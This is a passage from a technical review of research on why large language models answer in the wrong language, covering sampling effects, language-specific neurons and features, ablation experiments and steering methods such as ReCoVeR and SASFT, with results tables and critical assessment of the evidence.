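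A switch may also involve a stronger signal for the new language. Deng and colleagues link switches to unusually high values of features for the language the model switches into. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents tools for studying Qwen models, follows such a feature for Chinese from token to token around the switch. *Latent Mechanisms of Code-Switching in Large Language Models* compares three ways of finding features that control language, based on how strongly they respond, how often they respond, and how a language model describes them. A switch from Thai to Chinese could come from too little control of Thai, too strong a push towards Chinese, or both, and the output would look the same in each case.

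### Do stray words and whole answers in the wrong language have the same cause?

Sampling settings affect the two kinds of error very differently. Marchisio and colleagues varied the temperature and the nucleus cutoff for Command R. They separately tested beam search, which keeps several partial answers at each step and looks for the most probable complete one. The table gives the lowest and highest averages across settings for LPR and the word-level pass rate (WPR).

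| Task and measure | Nucleus sampling | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Same language as user, WPR | 86.5–97.6% | 97.8–99.0% |
| Same language as user, LPR | 96.8–98.9% | 98.5–99.0% |
| Language requested in English, WPR | 80.1–94.6% | 94.9–97.1% |
| Language requested in English, LPR | 64.0–68.2% | 68.4–74.1% |

In the sampling tests, WPR changed by 11 to 15 points and LPR by only 2 to 4. Better sampling prevents many stray words, but it can't do much when the model generates a whole line in the wrong language.

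Beam search even made some line-level errors more common. When the user asked in English for an answer in another language, Command R's LPR fell from 74.1% with one beam to 68.4% with ten, and from 73.9% to 65.6% for languages outside the Indo-European family. A wider search should find answers with a higher total probability, yet more of the answers it found contained lines in the wrong language. The failures therefore can't be just accidents of sampling, though other side effects of beam search, such as a preference for short answers in some systems, might contribute.

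The wording of the request also mattered. Command R had an LPR of about 85% when a separate sentence named the language, as in "Respond in French", but 69% when the language was part of the task, as in "Write an essay in Korean". The stored output vectors were the same in both cases. The prompts differed in other ways too, but the result suggests a problem in how the model uses the request, well before it chooses among tokens.

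*Language-Aware Token Boosting* found an even larger effect in Llama 3 8B. When asked in Arabic for a summary, with no language specified, the model answered in the wrong language 98.3% of the time. Naming Arabic in the prompt reduced this to 5.6%. The paper's method, which adds the same amount to the logit of every token in the desired script, reduced it to 0%. This leaves the relative probabilities of the boosted tokens unchanged, for the same reason that the language factor cancels out in the toy model. The summaries also overlapped with the references slightly more than those from the explicit prompt alone.

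The French results suggest that the added amount caused only part of the drop from 98.3%. In French, the error rate fell from 40.6% to 0.2%, even though the method selects tokens by script and so must have boosted English words along with French ones. The boosted runs probably also named the language in the prompt, which had already lowered the French rate to 0.2% on its own. The prompt accounted for most of the drop, and boosting removed some of the remaining errors.

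Llama 3's failures also tend to affect whole answers. In Nie and colleagues' test of the original model, the average LPR was 36.5%, and 39.9% of individual lines were in the right language. If the model usually switched halfway through an answer, the line figure should be much higher, because failing answers would contain many lines in the right language. The small gap suggests that most failing answers were in English from the beginning, though one-line answers would also keep the gap small.

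Llama 3 8B must also choose English far more often than Command R does, especially at the start of an answer, where there are no earlier Hindi words to keep it in Hindi. If it slipped at Command R's rate of 0.6% per token, about 55% of 100-token answers would contain no slips, even if it never recovered from the slips it made. Its LPR in Hindi was 8%.

The two kinds of error can still overlap. Three cases in Marchisio and colleagues' small Chinese sample began with one English token and continued as English lines. But the usual causes seem to differ. Chance and long output vectors explain a fair share of stray words, and a remedy at the last step, such as the gate, removes most of them. Whole answers in the wrong language depend mainly on how the prompt specifies the language and on multilingual tuning. In Command R, that tuning nearly eliminated line-level errors but left more stray words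 than the base model produced. The best explanation for wrong-language answers is a faulty selection signal, whether the model lost the information about the question's language or learned not to use it. That signal could come from a distinct mechanism or from weights throughout the network that also handle content, and the tuned lens would show the same late failure in either case.

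## Does removing language-related parts change the language or the content?

A double dissociation would require one removal that changes only the language of an answer and another that changes only its content. Researchers have mostly removed either neurons or features that an auxiliary network finds in the residual stream. In both cases they first have to decide which parts are related to language, and how they choose affects the result.

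### How researchers find language-related neurons

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a selection method that many later studies have adopted. They ran Wikipedia text through a model, 100 million tokens per language, and recorded how often each neuron was active, meaning that its value was above zero. They then calculated how evenly each neuron's activity was spread across the languages:

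share for one language = activation probability for that language ÷ sum of the probabilities for all languages

entropy = −Σ share × ln(share)

A neuron that responds to a single language has an entropy near 0, while one that responds equally to four languages has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. Here are four invented neurons:

| Neuron | French | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
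| A | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.39 |
| D | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.40 |

Neuron D has the same entropy as A but is hardly ever active. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, but to exclude neurons like D, they also required each to exceed a minimum activation probability in at least one language. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the minimum was 0.515.

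"Language-specific" is a loose label for the neurons that remain. Neuron B could pass and would then count as specific to both French and Spanish, a point that *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) also makes. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies the method to programming languages, warns that the results depend heavily on the thresholds. The method also doesn't show what a neuron does. A neuron that is active on French text may help the model read French, spell French words or choose French as the output language, and only the last is language selection.

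In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) treated each neuron as a small language classifier. For each neuron, they ranked 3,000 texts, 500 in each of six languages, by the neuron's average value on each text. If all 500 French texts come first, the neuron gets an average precision of 1 for French, while a random order gives about 0.17. For each language, they kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest, whose values tend to drop on text in that language.

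Both teams found these neurons mainly in the first and last layers. In the largest Llama 2, which has 80 layers, Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 in the second layer, about 100 in each layer from 5 to 47, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues applied the entropy method to newer models and 21 languages. They found the neurons clustered in deeper layers, with more specialisation for non-Latin scripts.

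Neurons in the model's early and late layers are well placed to convert words into concepts and concepts into words, but selection of the output language may happen elsewhere. Dumas's team changed the output language without changing the content by patching Llama 2's middle layers, where both methods find few language-specific neurons.

### Switching the neurons off

Tang and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero, one language at a time. They first measured how well the model predicted real text. Removing a language's neurons mainly harmed prediction in that language, and the pattern held in Llama 2, BLOOM, Mistral and two other model families. They also had the largest Llama 2 answer translated questions, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows results for four of the six languages:

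| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers | Japanese answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Across all six languages, removing the neurons for a language lowered the scores of answers in that language by an average of 1.39 points and those of answers in other languages by 0.63. Removing random neurons made almost no difference on average. The effect is therefore only partly selective. French scores fell about as much when the Spanish neurons were removed as when the French ones were.

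Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons, probably because the two languages share many characters. Some of these neurons may therefore respond to a script more than to a language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies the entropy method to both neurons and learned features, and its title states a similar view.

In one example, Tang and colleagues asked the model in Simplified Chinese to describe reaching the top of Mount Everest. Without its Simplified Chinese neurons, the model answered in a mixture of Traditional Chinese and English, and it replaced two of the characters in the mountain's name with Latin letters. The answer still described the climber's excitement at the summit, so the content largely survived. But the model had lost some of its ability to write Chinese as well as its tendency to stay in it.

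The scores can't separate these two effects, because GPT-4 gave each answer a single number. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues raised a language's neurons to their average value for that language instead of switching them off. The share of answers in the right language rose from 70% to 96% on average, but the average score rose only from 3.79 to 3.95. In Indonesian, the share rose from 40% to 99% and the score from 4.16 to 4.28. These results suggest that answering in the right language had little effect on GPT-4's scores. If so, the much larger losses after removal probably came from worse writing rather than from a switch to English. However, forcing the neurons on may have made the text slightly worse, which would have offset the gain from using the right language.

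### Forcing the neurons on

Kojima and colleagues tested whether forced neurons could choose a language by themselves. They asked models to translate English sentences into "a target language" without naming one, and fixed the 2,000 neurons for a language at their typical values for it. The table shows the share of outputs in that language and their BLEU score for translation quality:

| Model and forced language | Right language before | Right language after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
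|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, German | 0% | 66% | 2.6 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, French | 1% | 58% | 4.1 | 21.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, Chinese | 1% | 76% | 1.0 | 11.5 |
| BLOOM 1.7B, German | 0% | 56% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| BLOOM 1.7B, Chinese | 0% | 21% | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Forcing the neurons in Llama 2 changed the output language, and the model still translated the sentence. In BLOOM, it also changed the language of many outputs, but the text was often unrelated to the sentence. Forcing XGLM's German neurons tended to make it write the word "Deutsch". The Llama 2 result is the best evidence here that forcing neurons can change the language without destroying the content.

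Forcing the neurons also degraded the output. When the prompt named German, Llama 2 already answered in German 96% of the time. Forcing the German neurons raised this to 99% but lowered BLEU from 32.8 to 24.4, so the forced values must have interfered with the translation. With too many forced neurons, generally more than 1,000 to 10,000, the text deteriorated and eventually collapsed.

Forcing these 2,000 neurons also rarely overrode an explicit instruction. When the prompt asked for German, forcing the French neurons produced French only 3% of the time, and forcing the Spanish ones produced Spanish 1% of the time. Kojima and colleagues suggest that naming a language activates its own neurons, which then cancel the effect of the forced ones. The instruction could also act through parts of the model that their method didn't select. In one exception, the prompt asked for Japanese, and forcing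 the Chinese neurons raised the share of Chinese output from 0% to 96%. The two languages' neurons overlapped more than those of other pairs in this model.

Both studies mainly used base models, so neither shows what happens to these neurons when tuning causes language confusion. Researchers have to start from a chat model that makes this error to find out.

### Removing 100 neurons from a confused chat model

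*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* does this with the chat version of Llama 3 8B. Nie, Schmid and Schütze had traced its errors to the last few layers with the tuned lens, and they then looked for the neurons responsible. At the position just before each confusion point, they measured how much each neuron raised the probability of the wrong token:

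importance = ln(probability with the neuron's output) − ln(probability without it)

Nie and colleagues measured a neuron's importance by how much its output raises the log probability of a word. They calculated the probability with and without the neuron's output, each time treating the residual stream at the neuron's layer as if it were the final vector. For example, a neuron that raises the probability of an English word from 0.20 to 0.25 has an importance of ln(0.25 ÷ 0.20) = 0.22.

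The highest scores were concentrated in the final layers, which is consistent with the tuned-lens result, but the measure favours late neurons. It captures a neuron's direct effect on the next token and leaves out any effect through later layers. A middle-layer neuron could cause later layers to produce Korean and still score close to zero.

Nie and colleagues compared three ways of choosing 100 neurons to set to zero:

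- Frequency: the neurons that were most often among the 300 most important in a failing response.
- Total importance: the neurons with the highest sum of scores over all failing responses.
- Comparison: the neurons whose importance fell most between the original model and the copy tuned on multilingual instructions, given the same input.

The comparison method aims to spare neurons that the model needs for general purposes, since those should stay important after multilingual tuning. The table gives the percentage of lines in the right language:

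| Language | No edit | Frequency | Total importance | Comparison | Multilingual copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 74.3 | 75.1 | 93.4 | 97.1 | 99.8 |
| Chinese | 24.0 | 22.1 | 80.6 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| Russian | 28.2 | 27.7 | 50.3 | 89.4 | 100.0 |
| Turkish | 37.6 | 36.5 | 67.6 | 57.3 | 96.9 |
| Japanese | 17.4 | 19.3 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 95.8 |
| Korean | 23.5 | 23.1 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 100.0 |
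| Average of 14 languages | 35.7 | 35.8 | 67.1 | 77.8 | 97.9 |

This effect is large given that 100 neurons are only about 0.02% of the model's total (14,336 in each of 32 layers). It also carried over to new prompts. When the researchers chose the neurons on one set of questions and tested them on another, average accuracy still rose from 39.9% to 74.3%.

Nie and colleagues' figures don't support their further claim that the edit matches multilingual tuning for most languages. On average, the edit closed about two-thirds of the gap, and it came within ten points of the multilingual copy in only four of the 14 languages: Portuguese, Chinese, Spanish and Italian. In Korean, most lines were still in the wrong language. The paper's earlier intervention, replacing the first wrong token, had raised the same measure to 71.4% across these languages and did better than the neuron edit in Korean and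 Japanese.

#### Did the content survive?

Nie and colleagues tested the edited model on two classification tasks. On XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, average accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9%. On classifying product reviews as positive or negative, it fell from 98.4% to 98.2%.

XNLI accuracy changed more in individual languages than its average suggests. It fell from 46% to 37% in Vietnamese and from 37% to 30% in Russian, and rose from 46% to 52% in Turkish. Guessing among three answers would give 33%, so the original model could barely do the task, and the test would not detect many kinds of damage. The review task is so easy that a moderately damaged model might still pass.

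Both tasks also ask for a label, whereas language confusion affects written answers. For written answers, perplexity, which is lower when another language model can predict the text more easily, fell from 25.8 to 21.8 after the edit. This suggests that the text didn't become less fluent, but the two figures are hard to compare because many of the unedited answers were in English and the edited ones weren't. None of these tests shows whether an answer that changed from English to Hindi still contained the same information.

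#### What the 100 neurons do

The study reports no test with 100 random neurons. The frequency method is a partial substitute, since removing 100 neurons that were often important had no effect on average. The choice of neurons therefore matters, though this doesn't show that the fault starts in the neurons removed.

Suppose multilingual tuning strengthened a signal for Korean in the middle layers. Late neurons that promote English words would then become less active and less important, even if tuning hadn't changed them. The comparison method would select these neurons because they respond to the fault in the middle layers, and removing them would reduce the confusion by blocking its last step.

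In terms of the toy model, the edit seems to lower the English score. This is close to what one would expect, because the researchers chose the neurons because they raised the probability of wrong tokens, and those tokens were mostly English. The edit's success fits a strong English default at least as well as it fits a damaged mechanism for selecting Korean.

### Removing features instead of neurons

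A single neuron may take part in several unrelated concepts, so removing it can have side effects. Sparse autoencoders are meant to avoid this. They approximate a residual-stream vector as a sum of learned directions, of which only a few are active at a time:

vector ≈ constant + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Each direction *d* is called a feature, and *a* is its activation. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) scores each feature by its average activation on text in one language minus its average on text in the others. One feature in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B averaged 16.51 on Chinese text, 4.69 on Japanese, 2.49 on Korean and less on the other seven languages. Its average over the nine other languages was 1.10, so its score for Chinese was 16.51 − 1.10 = 15.41.

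The features depend on the preceding text as well as the current word. When the researchers put a Spanish sentence before a French or Korean noun, the Spanish feature became more active on the noun and the feature for the noun's own language became less active. This result fits a signal that selects the output language, since such a signal has to persist across a foreign name or a borrowed word. It also fits a feature that only records the language of the preceding text.

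The researchers removed the two highest-scoring features for each language, one layer at a time, by subtracting the vector's component in each feature's direction, as in *Amnesic Probing*. They then measured the loss, which is high when the model gives real text a low probability. The loss rose far more for text in that language than for text in others. Removing two French features together sometimes raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of their separate effects, while the loss on Japanese text barely changed. The loss on Spanish text rose in some layers, where one of the two French features was also among the top two for Spanish.

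If these features carried concepts that all languages share, removing them should have raised the loss on Japanese too. They must carry something more specific to French, but the loss can't show whether the model uses it to choose French or to know French. In the toy model before tuning, "eau" has a probability of 0.84, which gives a loss of −ln(0.84) = 0.18. Lowering the French score from 3 to 0 leaves the concept intact but makes English more likely than French, and the loss rises to 1.36. The loss also rises, to 0.82, if the model can't tell water from milk but its choice of language is unaffected. Deng and colleagues would have needed to have the damaged model write answers and check both their language and their content.

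### Features that rise before a switch

In *SASFT*, Deng and colleagues applied these features to actual language confusion. They collected responses in which five models had switched unexpectedly to Chinese and measured the Chinese feature's value at each token. They took the value before the autoencoder sets negative numbers to zero, so they could also see changes below zero. In all five models, the value was higher at the token just before the switch than at earlier tokens.

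They then intervened at that token in the final layer:

*x*′ = *x* − λ*d*

Here *x* is the residual-stream vector, *d* is the direction of the Chinese feature, and λ sets how much of it to subtract. The subtraction reduced switches to Chinese, and a larger λ reduced them further. Subtracting an English feature instead had little effect, so the improvement didn't come simply from disturbing the vector.

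This intervention does more than remove the feature, although the researchers call both interventions directional ablation. If *d* has length 1 and the vector has a component of 3 in that direction, removing the component leaves 0, while subtracting with λ = 10 leaves −7, which pushes the model away from Chinese. Because the change comes after the last layer, it acts almost directly on the token scores, or logits. Apart from a rescaling step, each logit changes by −λ times the dot product of *d* and the token's stored vector. The intervention would therefore work whenever the Chinese feature points in roughly the same direction as the vectors of Chinese tokens, whether or not the model uses that feature to select a language.

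*Qwen-Scope* presents the same experiments again, so it isn't independent confirmation. It adds one case in which a Qwen3 model, prompted in English, mixed Chinese into its answer. The researchers ranked the active features, found a strong one for Chinese and suppressed it during generation. The answer then stayed in English.

#### Training against the rise

Deng and colleagues found that they had to subtract a large amount in the final layer, which they attribute to Chinese features already present in earlier layers. Large changes can harm the model's other abilities, so they developed a training method, SASFT, that keeps the features low in several layers. It adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

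penalty = max(0, feature value − usual value in this language)

total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × penalty

Suppose the Chinese feature usually has a value of −2 on Thai text. If the value rises to 1 during a Thai training example, the penalty is 3. If it falls to −3, there is no penalty. The method sums the penalties over the chosen features. It doesn't penalise Chinese features on Chinese text, so the model can still learn to write Chinese.

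The researchers trained five models to avoid unwanted Chinese, Russian or Korean, with two amounts of data for each, which makes 30 comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning. SASFT more than halved the share of responses containing the unwanted language in 23 of them:

| Model and unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | Penalty on token probabilities | SASFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Korean | 3.45% | 1.18% | 0.73% |
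| Gemma 2 9B, Russian | 0.12% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese | 1.16% | 0.42% | 0.28% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Korean | 0.36% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3 8B, Chinese | 0.96% | 0.70% | 0.66% |

These results are for the larger amount of data. The middle column shows a simpler method that directly penalises the probability of tokens in the unwanted language. SASFT did better in all 30 comparisons, which suggests that acting on the features inside the model helps more than only suppressing their effect on the output. This isn't conclusive, because the two penalties may not have been equally strong.

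Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, translation and programming changed little. For the models trained to avoid Chinese on the smaller dataset, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 4.1. These tests provide broader evidence that content is preserved than Nie and colleagues' two classification tasks do. But because SASFT retrains the whole model, we can't tell from these results which parts were responsible.

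Training on several layers at once worked better and more consistently than training on one, which counts against a control mechanism confined to a single layer. Lowering the features of the unwanted language also reduced switches more than raising those of the desired one. Stray words may therefore come more from too strong a signal for the new language than from too weak a signal for the old one.

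### Have researchers found the right parts?

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 neurons account almost completely for how Llama 3.1 8B matches a verb to its subject, as in "the parents are". Neurons explained this behaviour as compactly as sparse autoencoder features did, provided that the researchers measured importance well. This result challenges a common justification for using sparse autoencoders, which is that individual neurons are too mixed to interpret.

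They also used a stricter test than the language studies. The behaviour had to persist when everything outside a set of neurons was held at its average, and disappear when the set itself was held at its average. Nobody has reported both results for the neurons or features described here. Neither Nie and colleagues' set nor Kojima and colleagues' set seems likely to pass, because Korean answers remained mostly in the wrong language after Nie and colleagues' edit, and an explicit request for German overrode Kojima and colleagues' forced neurons.

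The measure used to identify language-related neurons can also change the conclusions. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested several claims about the internal structure of language models on 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They ranked neurons by multiplying each neuron's activity by the output's sensitivity to that activity, then removed the top-ranked neurons and measured the loss on new sentences in each language. They conclude that language-specific structure can be localised. But the removal damaged performance more in some languages than in others, and this pattern reversed when they instead ranked neurons by how much their activity differed between languages.

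The evidence that language-related neurons exist is thus stronger than the evidence for any claim about which language depends more on its own neurons. For example, it would be risky to infer much from Tang and colleagues' finding that the largest Llama 2 has 836 English neurons and about 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages.

Wu and colleagues also show why researchers should choose neurons on one set of data and test them on another. In one representative model, the neurons that best identified a concept such as a city scored about 6 on a standard measure of selectivity, but only about 2 on new data. Nie and colleagues did this by testing on a second set of questions.

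#### Why neurons can't be the whole mechanism

A feed-forward neuron takes input only from the vector at its own position in the text, and only attention moves information between positions. When a user asks a question in Korean, the model has to move information about the language from the question to the position where the answer begins. Some attention heads must therefore help determine the output language, even if neurons do the remaining computation.

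Earlier experiments fit this. Dumas's team found a signal for the output language at the end of a prompt, which must have arrived there through attention. Zhang and Yu found two attention heads that helped select the English past tense.

"Neurons" in these studies may include parts of attention. Kojima and colleagues count 1,359,872 neurons in the smallest Llama 2, or 42,496 per layer, while Tang and colleagues count about 11,000 per layer in the same model. The figure of 42,496 equals the total number of outputs from all the attention and feed-forward matrices in a layer. The "neurons" that changed Llama 2's output language when their values were forced therefore probably included both attention and feed-forward outputs.

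### Do these results form a double dissociation?

Tang and colleagues' results include a double dissociation, but it is between two languages rather than between language and content. Chinese answers scored 2.46 without the Chinese neurons and 3.69 without the French ones. French answers scored 3.56 without the Chinese neurons and 2.50 without the French ones. This is the pattern that Davies requires, but it nearly disappears between French and Spanish. French answers scored 2.50 without the French neurons and 2.57 without the Spanish ones, and removing random neurons sometimes made a larger difference than that.

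A double dissociation between French and Chinese shows that a model has some separate parts for each language, but not that the choice of language is separate from content. A model that handled French and Chinese in entirely different parts, each mixing content and language, would give the same result.

Removing 100 neurons from Llama 3 and training against Chinese features both changed the output language and had small effects on other abilities. None of these studies also removed content-related parts of the same model to check whether its answers would get worse but stay in the right language. Anthropic's experiment on Claude comes closest, since swapping the features for "small" and "hot" changed the answer but not its language. However, the experiment replaced a concept instead of removing it, and the answers were single words.

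If an experiment removes only language-related parts, a change in language is weak evidence for a separate control mechanism. In Llama 3, many English answers may have been only slightly more probable than answers in the user's language, so a small removal could switch the language even if it affected no dedicated mechanism. The experiments make it likely that some parts affect the output language much more than the content, but they don't establish that those parts form a separate control system or that researchers have found all of them. Lasnier and colleagues' design for attention heads, which tests removing language-related heads and removing content-related heads, would be a fairer test if researchers applied it to a chat model that confuses languages.

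## Can steering change the output language and leave the meaning intact?

Forcing neurons to fixed values changed Llama 2's output language but made the translations worse. Steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream, might do less damage if the vector encodes little besides the output language.

### How to build a language vector

Most methods start with parallel text, which consists of the same sentences in several languages. Researchers run the sentences through the model, average the residual-stream vectors for each language at a given layer, and subtract one average from another:

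steering vector = average for target language − average for source language

Here is an invented example with two sentences and vectors of only two numbers:

| Sentence | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| About food | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| About trains | (1, 2) | (−1, 6) |
| Average | (3, 1) | (1, 5) |

The French average minus the English average is (−2, 4). Both averages contain the same two topics in equal amounts, so the topics cancel, leaving only the difference between the languages. Adding this difference to the English vector for the food sentence, (5, 0), gives (3, 4), the French vector for the same sentence.

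Without parallel text, the topics might not cancel. Suppose the English text was only about food and the French text only about trains. The difference would be (−1, 6) − (5, 0) = (−6, 6). Adding that to the English vector for food would give (−1, 6), the French vector for trains, so the intervention would change the meaning as well as the language.

The example assumes that French differs from English by the same amount in every sentence. In a real model the difference probably varies, and the vector captures only its average. The strength of the intervention also matters. Adding (−2, 4) three times turns (5, 0) into (−1, 12), which is far beyond any French vector in the table. Later layers may not process such an unfamiliar input correctly.

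### ReCoVeR

Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, calculated these averages at every layer from FLORES-200, a collection of sentences translated into 200 languages. They subtracted the average over all languages from the average for each one, so that no single language serves as the reference point:

language part = average for this language − average over all languages

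In the invented example, the average over both languages is (2, 3), so the French part is (−1, 2) and the English part is (1, −2).

If the answer should be in the prompt's language, the method adds that language's part. If the user asks for a different language, it adds the requested language's part and subtracts the prompt language's part. In both cases it scales the resulting vector to length 1, multiplies it by a chosen strength, and adds it at every layer and at every token except the first. In most settings it then restores each residual-stream vector to its original length to keep the model from breaking down.

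A second version, ReCoVeR+, also learns a small correction that depends on the current vector and the language parts. The researchers trained it on 4,400 instructions and answers that GPT-4o had translated into a mixture of 18 languages.

They tested both versions on the chat models Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). Besides the Language Confusion Benchmark, they used MultiQ, a set of questions translated into many languages, and CrossSum, where the model writes a summary in a different language from the article. The table shows the line-level pass rate (LPR), which they define as the share of lines in the right language.

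| Test | Model | No steering | Fixed vector | Trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, same language as user | Llama 3.1 | 98.7% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| | Qwen 2.5 | 98.3% | 97.7% | 98.5% |
| | Gemma 2 | 88.4% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| Benchmark, language requested in English | Llama 3.1 | 91.0% | 97.9% | 97.0% |
| | Qwen 2.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | 97.0% |
| | Gemma 2 | 81.8% | 94.5% | 96.6% |
| MultiQ, language requested in another language | Llama 3.1 | 33.1% | 93.7% | 91.4% |
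| | Qwen 2.5 | 58.0% | 88.1% | 90.9% |
| | Gemma 2 | 35.7% | 76.1% | 83.0% |
| CrossSum | Llama 3.1 | 49.8% | 96.0% | 98.9% |
| | Qwen 2.5 | 73.7% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| | Gemma 2 | 51.0% | 85.0% | 88.1% |

The fixed vector helped a lot when the user asked for an answer in a different language, but it barely helped when the answer should have been in the user's own language.

Without steering, the models scored low on MultiQ because they tended to stay in the language of the prompt when asked in, say, German or Turkish to answer in another language. The benchmark's English prompts can't reveal this kind of confusion. Llama wrote only 11.9% of lines in English when asked in another language to answer in English. The default that steering has to overcome is therefore not always English.

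#### Effects on the answers

Steering did little harm when the output was already in the right language. Llama's Spanish summaries of English articles were all in Spanish with or without the fixed vector, and their word overlap with the reference summaries was the same (0.29 on ROUGE-1). Gemma's accuracy on MultiQ questions that called for an English answer went from 48.8% without steering to 48.3% with it. When Llama had to summarize Spanish articles in French, steering raised the share of summaries written in French from 0% to 100%, and the overlap rose from 0.17 to 0.23.

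The results were worse for languages with less training data. On MultiQ, an answer counts as accurate only if it is both correct and in the expected language, so accuracy should rise when more answers are in that language. In Swahili, the fixed vector raised Llama's LPR from 38.6% to 72.4%, but accuracy fell from 22.2% to 13.1%. In Basque, LPR rose from 48.1% to 92.1%, and accuracy fell from 16.2% to 13.7%. Steering must have spoiled some answers that had counted as accurate.

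Even on average, accuracy rose much less than LPR. Llama's LPR rose from 33.1% to 93.7%, while its accuracy rose from 16.6% to 25.4%. Dividing accuracy by LPR suggests that about half of the answers in the right language were correct before steering and about a quarter afterwards. This comparison is rough, because the answers that steering moved into the right language may have been to harder questions.

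The trained version, ReCoVeR+, raised Llama's accuracy further, to 40.6%, but it seems to have learned more than language control. When Gemma answered in the user's language, ReCoVeR+ raised accuracy by 8.9 points but LPR by only 1.1. Training on thousands of good answers probably made the model better at answering questions.

Sterz and colleagues also ran Llama on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, in five languages. The fixed vector changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. But the model only had to output the letter of an option, so the test shows that its knowledge remained usable under steering, but doesn't show whether written answers keep their meaning. In one of the researchers' own examples, steering changed the answer. A German prompt asked Llama to name, in French, the star closest to Earth. The unsteered model answered "Proxima Centauri" in German. The steered model named the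 Sun in ungrammatical French, which is correct but isn't a translation of the original answer.

### Other ways to find the direction

Sterz and colleagues compared ReCoVeR with LSI, a method another team presented at COLING 2025. LSI trains a probe to find the entries of the residual-stream vector that best identify a language. It then measures how those entries change when the prompt includes an example in the target language, and adds that change during generation. LSI slightly reduced confusion when the model was supposed to answer in the user's language, but it lowered Llama's accuracy on MultiQ from 64.4% to 52.8%. For requests in languages other than English, it barely changed Llama's LPR, which makes sense because its vectors are designed to steer the model away from English. LSI's developers might have found better settings for these models.

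Some methods look for a direction that separates languages, instead of simply subtracting averages. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Lopo, Habibi and colleagues, 2025) uses linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups, on a middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Translations of a sentence have very similar vectors in that layer (average cosine similarity 0.92, compared with 0.38 in the last layer), but a linear probe could still identify the language with a score of about 90 out of 100. The paper's method, ITLC, averages each language's vectors along the 100 most useful directions and drops directions that contribute little to identifying that language. It then adds the target language's average minus the source language's average.

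*Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev, 2025) applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most, to parallel translations, where much of the variation comes from language. A single direction identified the language 95% to 99% of the time. This result doesn't show whether adding that direction changes the output.

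### CLaS-Bench

*CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test for the many steering methods, which had each been tested on different tasks. It has 70 open-ended questions, such as how to deal with stress or how a medieval knight would introduce himself at a banquet. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the questions, giving parallel versions in 32 languages. For each target language, the model receives all 70 questions in all 32 languages (2,240 prompts) and should answer in the target language.

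The fastText classifier checks whether each answer is in the target language. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, rates the answer's relevance as 0 for unrelated or useless text, 1 for a partly relevant answer, and 2 for a clearly relevant and coherent one. The benchmark averages each score and combines the two averages with a harmonic mean, as the earlier benchmark does with line and word scores.

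The table gives the average results for the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Aya Expanse 8B, a model from Cohere designed for many languages. "Difference of averages" is the subtraction described above, applied at one layer.

| Method | Llama, right language | Llama, relevance | Aya, right language | Aya, relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request in English, no steering | 54.8% | 88.5% | 94.7% | 87.5% |
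| Request in target language, no steering | 53.5% | 90.4% | 90.6% | 92.4% |
| Difference of averages | 83.5% | 85.5% | 80.7% | 92.1% |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.2% | 80.0% | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| Probe direction | 34.0% | 85.2% | 8.6% | 93.8% |
| Difference of sparse-autoencoder features | 29.5% | 74.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 13.9% | 79.3% | 7.0% | 94.3% |
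| Principal components | 48.6% | 8.9% | 3.7% | 94.3% |

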